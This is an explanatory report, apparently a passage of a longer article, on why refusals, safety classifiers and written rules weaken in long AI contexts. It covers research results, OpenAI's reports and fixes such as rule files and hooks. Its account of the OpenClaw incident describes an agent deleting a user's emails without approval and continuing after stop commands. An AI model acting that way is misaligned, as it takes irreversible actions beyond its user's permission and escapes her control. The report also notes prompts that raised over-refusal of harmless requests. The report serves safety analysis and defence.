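A rising refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar rise with harmless questions that contained a false assumption. The share that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 79% at 512,000. In a test with only harmful requests, such behaviour would look like an improvement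 in safety.

In a small share of cases, the agents refused only after using a tool, for example to search for information. Longer filler made these late refusals a larger share of the total, especially for Grok 4 Fast. In a real system, the steps before the refusal might already have done some harm.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast kept more of their ability to carry out harmful tasks when the filler came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that attention methods such as rotary embeddings and sliding windows may handle very distant tokens poorly, because training texts rarely require a model to use them. They did not test this explanation, which attributes the effect partly to training data. They accessed the models through companies' APIs, which may add their own safety filters, and they note that finding the cause would require models whose internals researchers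 can change. Their comparison of filler positions measured how much of the task the agents completed, not how often they refused.

### Harm that a model has to infer

If distance itself weakened refusal, the position of the harmful material should matter. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both position and context length in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They gave 15 models texts in which a harmful aim was either stated outright or left for the model to infer. An answer counted as safe unless it fully served the harmful aim, so some safe answers were only partial refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe answers with no added text and in contexts of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

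| Model | Stated, none | Stated, 16,000 | Stated, 64,000 | Inferred, none | Inferred, 16,000 | Inferred, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |

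Most models reliably refused requests that stated a harmful aim, even at 64,000 tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash did not. When models had to infer the aim, they gave many unsafe answers even without added text, so long contexts can't be the main cause of the problem. Added text made answers less safe on average, with nearly all of the decline occurring by 16,000 tokens, but Qwen3-Next became safer.

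Fu and colleagues tested the effect of position in only one model, GPT-oss-120b, and its share of safe answers was similar whether the relevant material was near the start, middle or end. This is evidence against any effect that grows steadily with distance. Sliding windows could still have an effect, because the model's windows cover only 128 tokens and would exclude nearly all of the text in every position. But windows that small can't easily explain why safety fell further between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, since most of the material was already outside them at 16,000.

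The models could also find and use the material. When Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful aims with harmless ones, GPT-oss-120b inferred them correctly in 95% to 100% of cases at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash was as accurate, although it gave safe answers to only 6% of the harmful versions. The harmless tests don't show how the models processed the harmful versions, but they make it unlikely that rotary angles or windows kept the models from finding the text.

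The amount of reasoning before the answer had a large effect. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers in 12% of cases with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. Without added text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. The weights, encoding and windows were the same throughout. One possible reason is that the models recognise harmful aims less often when they reason less. In its reasoning text at 16,000 tokens, the smaller GPT-oss-20b failed to recognise the aim as harmful in 73% of cases with low effort, compared with 13% with high effort.

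Safe answers also became more common when Fu and colleagues added a system prompt instructing models to consider whether the combined information could do harm. In the hardest kind of test at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b's share of safe answers rose from 40% to 95%, and GPT-4.1's from 13% to 67%. GPT-oss-20b has sliding-window layers, yet a safety rule tens of thousands of tokens earlier still changed its answers. Unlike the rule about logs, this one applied to the only question in the context, so the model did not have to keep following it through hours of other work. The prompt also increased refusals of sensitive but harmless requests. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of them with the prompt and 2% without it.

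### Safety classifiers and long texts

Many operators supplement the main model's refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. For a long text, this is a kind of needle test in which the classifier has to detect a harmful passage without being told what to look for.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open classifiers on labelled passages from 17 safety benchmarks, which they surrounded with Wikipedia text for a total of 256 to 32,768 words. They discarded any filler text that at least one of a set of classifiers had marked as unsafe. On average, the 13 classifiers detected 76% of the unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 25% in the longest. They recognised safe texts about as well at both lengths.

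Detection also fell with other kinds of filler. Between the shortest and longest texts, the average for six of the classifiers fell by 41 points in chat conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese Wikipedia articles. Filler on the same subject as the unsafe passage raised detection by 2 to 4 points. In the mathematics tests described earlier, by contrast, similar problems distracted models far more than unrelated text did. A classifier only has to decide whether there is harm anywhere in the text, so related filler may make it more sensitive to the subject without offering a competing answer.

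The classifiers came from base models with different kinds of attention. The table shows the percentage of unsafe passages that six of them detected.

| Classifier | Base model | Sliding windows | 256 words | About 4,000 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | None | 92 | 87 | 50 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen3-8B | None | 83 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66 | 26 | 15 |
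| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | gpt-oss-20b | 128 tokens | 84 | 81 | 69 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Gemma 3 4B | In most layers | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 9B | In half of the layers | 41 | 7 | 0 |

The type of attention doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The steadiest classifier and the one that fell to zero both have sliding windows, and the classifiers with full attention also differ widely. But these models vary in size, training and use of reasoning, so the comparison can't rule out an effect from the windows.

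### Dilution or distance

To separate dilution from the effect of length, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled texts with copies of the unsafe passage instead of Wikipedia articles. Detection then fell from 85% to 67.5%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points with the articles. They conclude that dilution is the main cause of the decline.

However, repeating the passage removes distance as well as dilution, because one copy is always close to the end of the text. Even a windowed layer can attend to that copy, and the rotary angles involved all occurred in training. A classifier that could use only the last few hundred words would do well on the repeated texts and badly on the others. The 33-point difference therefore doesn't separate the loss caused by competing text from the loss caused by distance.

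In a more informative experiment, they masked the filler in texts of about 8,000 to 32,768 words, so that six full-attention classifiers could attend only to the unsafe passage and the fixed instructions around it. Detection rose from 48% to 70%. When the classifiers could see an equally long piece of filler instead of the unsafe passage, detection fell to 24%. If the masked tokens kept their positions, as is usual with this method, masking removed the competition for attention without changing the distance to the unsafe passage. The 22-point gain would then be fairly direct evidence of dilution.

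Distance alone also doesn't explain the effect of position. When the classifiers checked answers, they detected unsafe passages best at the start of the text and no better at the end than in the middle. When they checked prompts, they did best at both ends. The gap between the ends and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at about 16,000. Chen, Wu and Hu link the difference between answers and prompts to the input format, because a classifier may learn to look for signs of harm at the beginning of an answer.

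Some other cause must explain the 18-point fall with repeated text. The paper mentions two possible causes, limits on context length and rotary angles beyond the trained range, but tests neither. Both are plausible, since 32,768 English words are more than 40,000 tokens, which is beyond Qwen3's native range. When the researchers compared two of the classifiers with their Qwen base models, they applied YaRN to keep the base models from collapsing. In the longest texts with Wikipedia filler, WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3 also produced no valid label in more than a third of cases, which were counted as errors.

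### Attention to unsafe passages and two repairs

Chen, Wu and Hu measured attention in the same six classifiers at the last token before the verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell only by a factor of three to five, while the text became 128 times as long. The heads evidently still weighted the passage more heavily than the other text, but not by enough to maintain its share. The "unsafe" score fell relative to the "safe" score, and in several classifiers it was often the lower of the two. With repeated text, the unsafe passages' share of attention rose, and the scores showed no general shift towards "safe".

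The 5% of heads that attended most strongly to the unsafe passage accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. Most of these heads already had a similar role in the base models, and safety training had strengthened them. To test whether such heads affected detection, the researchers chose the 5% that most consistently attended more to the unsafe passage than to the filler, and multiplied their attention to the passage by eight. Detection rose by 6 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads brought no improvement. Low attention in these heads therefore causes some of the missed detections, though the gain was much smaller than the gain from masking the filler.

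These findings led to two repairs that require no further training. The simpler one cuts a text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately and raises an alarm if any chunk seems unsafe. The other sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number τ below 1:

weight = softmax(q · k / (τ√d))

Setting τ = 0.5 doubles a key's lead over a competitor from 3 points to 6, so the key gets about 400 times as much weight as the competitor instead of about 20 times. Unlike the experiment that multiplied attention to the unsafe passage, this method doesn't require knowing where the passage is. It works only if the heads already score the passage higher than the filler.

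The next table shows averages for the six classifiers on test texts of all lengths, with settings chosen separately for each classifier, length and type of text. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts that a classifier detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Method | F1 score | False alarms on safe texts | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1.0× |
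| Separate chunks | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Sharpened heads | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

Checking texts in chunks worked better overall but raised more false alarms, because every chunk is another chance for a mistake. With 256-word chunks, the classifiers flagged 14% of safe texts that were 256 words long and 45% of those that were 32,768 words long. With 64-word chunks, they flagged 75% of the longest safe texts. The false alarm rate could be higher in real use, since the researchers had removed filler that classifiers found suspicious. Chunking also can't reveal harm that is apparent only when a reader combines information from several chunks, as in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

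### The missing test of architecture and refusal

In a search of preprints, we found no study that varied a language model's position encoding or trained window size and then measured its refusals, and none that measured refusals before and after context extension. The controlled training experiments described earlier used base models, which had not learned to refuse anything.

*SafeRoPE* (2026) alters rotary embeddings to prevent unsafe output, but in image generators. *LongSafety* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on safety examples of up to 32,000 tokens and prepared a version of the same examples without the long texts, a comparison that varies the training data but not the architecture. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), developers of methods that delete or compress cached tokens have optimised for perplexity or speed without measuring whether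 safety training still works.

*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest substitute for a window test. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 prompts, each with safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then a harmful request. After the model had processed the whole prompt, they deleted everything from its cache except the first four tokens and the last 30%, or roughly 650 tokens. This removed nearly all of the safety instructions but kept the request.

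| Qwen2.5-3B | Full cache | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by classifier, with safety instructions | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusals by classifier, without safety instructions | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Refusals by keyword, with safety instructions | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals by keyword, without safety instructions | 99.0% | 79.0% |

The classifier found almost no change after the deletion. A count of typical refusal phrases suggests that the model became less safe, but a human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of the 56 cases where the two methods differed. The model was still declining, but in words the count missed. It also refused nearly every request when the prompt had never contained safety instructions, so its refusals must have come from training. On another set of harmful prompts, the classifier's figure fell from 97% to 92.5%, so the deletion may have done some harm.

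By contrast, the same deletion method made models break the written secrecy rule discussed in the previous section. The two studies used different models and prompts, but together they suggest that written rules, including the rule about logs, are more vulnerable than trained refusal.

Trained refusal can still fail if the model no longer recognises the request. Ni and Lao (2026) found in *AnchorKV* that Llama 3.1 8B complied with adversarial requests more often when a compression method dropped part of the prompt. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested methods in which an encoder turns the text into a shorter series of vectors. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 96% to 37%, while Llama 2 7B's, with a different encoder, fell only from 97% to 86%. Unlike rotary embeddings and a hybrid model's windows, these methods change or remove the request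 itself.

Researchers could run a more direct test on existing models. They could switch the sliding window of an instruction-trained Mistral 7B on and off, as Kannekanti and colleagues did for recall, and place harmful requests on either side of the 4,096-token boundary. For rotary embeddings, they could compare refusals at the same text length before and after context extension. They would also need a control model with the same amount of further training on short texts, because further training alone can change how often a model refuses.

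## Reports from systems in use

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose which text a model received. When an assistant works for hours on someone's computer, other software chooses the text, and it can remove a rule before the model needs it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's accounts, files and messaging apps. Yue had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026). The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.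 But the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process.

Compaction replaces older context with a summary when the context window fills up. OpenSkyNet's *Compaction*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from early 2026, explains that the program summarises older conversation and keeps recent messages intact. Yue's instruction came before the large number of emails, so it was probably in the older part. If the summary kept the task of clearing the inbox but left out the condition, the model could have continued the task with no instruction to wait.

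The instruction's tokens were no longer in the context at that point, so no position encoding could have recovered it. Compaction also removes more than KV cache compression does, because the model computes new keys and values from the shortened text, and only the summary and the recent messages can influence it. The architecture could have mattered only indirectly, by limiting the size of the context window, since a larger window would have postponed compaction.

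This explanation rests on Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also presents it that way. The screenshot that Willison reproduced shows the agent's commands and Yue's messages, but not the summary. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue had searched the agent's configuration files beforehand and deleted such instructions, but later wrote that one might have remained. It could have encouraged the agent to act without approval, especially once the request to wait was gone.

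The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue restated the rule and asked whether the agent remembered it. The agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question contained the rule, so this answer doesn't show whether the model had any other record of it.

### Stop commands during the deletions

The agent also kept running commands after Yue told it to stop. Yue sent "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, a message beginning with "Stop" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, then ran to the computer and killed all the processes on it. Distance can't explain this part of the incident, because these were the most recent messages in the conversation.

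The stop commands may not have reached the model in time. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), another copy of OpenClaw's early documentation, describes a default setting that held messages sent during a task and delivered them together after the task ended. With that setting, the model would have kept deleting emails without the stop commands in its context. Yue may have used a different setting, so this is only a possible explanation.

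OpenClaw could also end a task without involving the model if it recognised a message as a stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was one such command, but none of Yue's three messages consisted of that word alone. Version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

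The developers later changed how the program handles other messages too. RealVco's *v2026.4.29* (2026) dates the new default to 29 April. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a message sent during a task now reaches the model before its next decision, but any tool already running finishes first. A single command that deletes hundreds of emails could therefore still run to the end.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

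OpenAI has described a different problem, in which ChatGPT's trained safeguards become less reliable as a conversation grows. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2025, gives the example of a user who mentions suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT might at first refer the user to a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI's explanation was that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

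The statement describes the problem more than it explains it. Since the weights stay the same, the training's effect on the model's answers must be degrading. The statement doesn't mention attention, position encodings or deleted text. It would fit a model that had learned to respond safely mostly in short conversations, one that imitated its own earlier replies, or one that stopped using an early warning sign.

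About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. This is consistent with the tests of GPT-oss-120b, which gave safe answers in long contexts far more often when it reasoned for longer.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports results for an updated GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the August version. OpenAI also tested long conversations based on realistic situations in which models were especially likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability as these conversations grew longer. The company says it combined further training with changes to the product. The two versions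 were less than two months apart, so a new attention design is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The next published measurements concerned requests that seem harmless unless the model connects them with something the user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so if the figures are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

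OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes on earlier statements that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations that don't include the original statements. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Whether a summary preserves a warning sign can therefore depend on what the model writing it was trained to keep.

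OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long autonomous runs. Training a model specifically to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gave no figures for either effect. The improvement suggests that the earlier training was at least part of the problem, although training can also help a model compensate for a weakness in its architecture.

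### Where to put instructions in a long prompt

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises users with 20,000 tokens or more of documents or data to put them near the top of the prompt, above the question, the instructions and any examples. An October 2025 version of the advice reported that putting questions at the end improved the quality of responses by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents. The advice dates back at least to Claude 2, when Anthropic suggested putting instructions at the end so that the model would recall them as well as possible.

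When the question comes after the documents, the causal mask prevents the model from using the question as it processes them. In Anthropic's tests, the benefits of putting the question last evidently outweighed this disadvantage.

The advice to put instructions at the end of the prompt is less useful for a session that keeps growing. If an operator puts the rule about logs at the end of the first prompt, the rule is close to the model's first reply, but a few hours later 100,000 tokens follow it. Repeating the rule can help, as the tests of reminders showed, but a person or program has to insert the reminder at the right time.

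### Keeping rules outside the conversation

For long sessions, developers recommend storing lasting rules in a file that the software reloads after compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Anthropic explains in its guide to the context window that compaction summarises the conversation, and that most of the material loaded at the start then reloads automatically.

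When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it doesn't restore rules that it loaded only on opening a matching file. These rules are part of the conversation, so they are summarised with the rest of it. Anthropic therefore advises moving any rule that has to persist to the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder. Claude Code also shortens long skill files, which contain instructions for particular tasks, by keeping only their beginnings, so the most important instructions should come first.

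OpenClaw offers similar protection. VelvetShark, one of its maintainers, advises putting lasting rules in files because instructions typed in the chat don't survive compaction. A later code change, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets operators choose which sections of an instruction file the program restores after compaction. The documentation's example includes a section called "Red Lines".

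A model may still fail to follow a rule after the rule is restored to its context. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for actions that must never happen. A hook is a script that runs before an action and can block it regardless of the model's output. VelvetShark likewise recommends permission gates and limits on the agent's tools.

An operator could use such a setting to block commands that delete files in the log folder. It would work even if no attention head attended to the written rule. But it would cover only the deletion methods the operator had foreseen, and a script that overwrote the logs might get past it. The written rule would still be useful in those cases.

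Anthropic also recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because, it says, Claude is less likely to follow longer files. McMillan detected no such effect in Claude Code but tested only one simple rule, so longer files may still cause problems when they contain many competing or conflicting rules.

### Diagnosing a broken rule

When an assistant breaks a rule, four checks can narrow down the cause.

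| Question | How to check | What a problem here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule still in the context? | Look at the exact text the model received just before the mistake, including any summary | The software removed the rule, so the model could not attend to it |
| Was the context within the trained length? | Compare its total length with the training length, not the advertised window | Unfamiliar rotary angles may have disrupted attention |
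| Could the model repeat the rule when asked? | Ask a copy of the session, without restating the rule | The model could not retrieve the rule, even with a prompt to look for it |
| Did later text contradict the rule? | Remove the conflicting text and run the step again | The model may have followed the later text instead |

This check comes first because the others assume that the rule was in the model's input. The full conversation is not enough to confirm this. OpenClaw keeps the whole history on disk even after compaction, so a rule can appear in the saved record but be missing from what the model received. In Claude Code, the /context command lists the loaded instruction files. For a message sent during a task, such as Yue's stop commands, it also matters when the software delivered it.

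The second check uses the length of the whole context because unfamiliar angles at long distances can also disrupt the use of nearby text. Developers of closed models rarely publish the training length. Users can instead repeat the task in a much shorter session, though this also reduces dilution.

For the third check, Yue could have asked, "What instructions did I give you about this inbox?" The fourth check should include the instruction files as well as the conversation. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two instructions that contradict each other.

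If none of these checks reveals a problem, a tester can replace the text between the rule and the mistake with unrelated text of the same length in tokens. If the model then follows the rule, the content of the original text, rather than its length, probably caused the mistake. If the model still fails, the tester can move the rule close to the end to see whether the rule's position matters. Each version needs several runs because a model's output can vary between runs.
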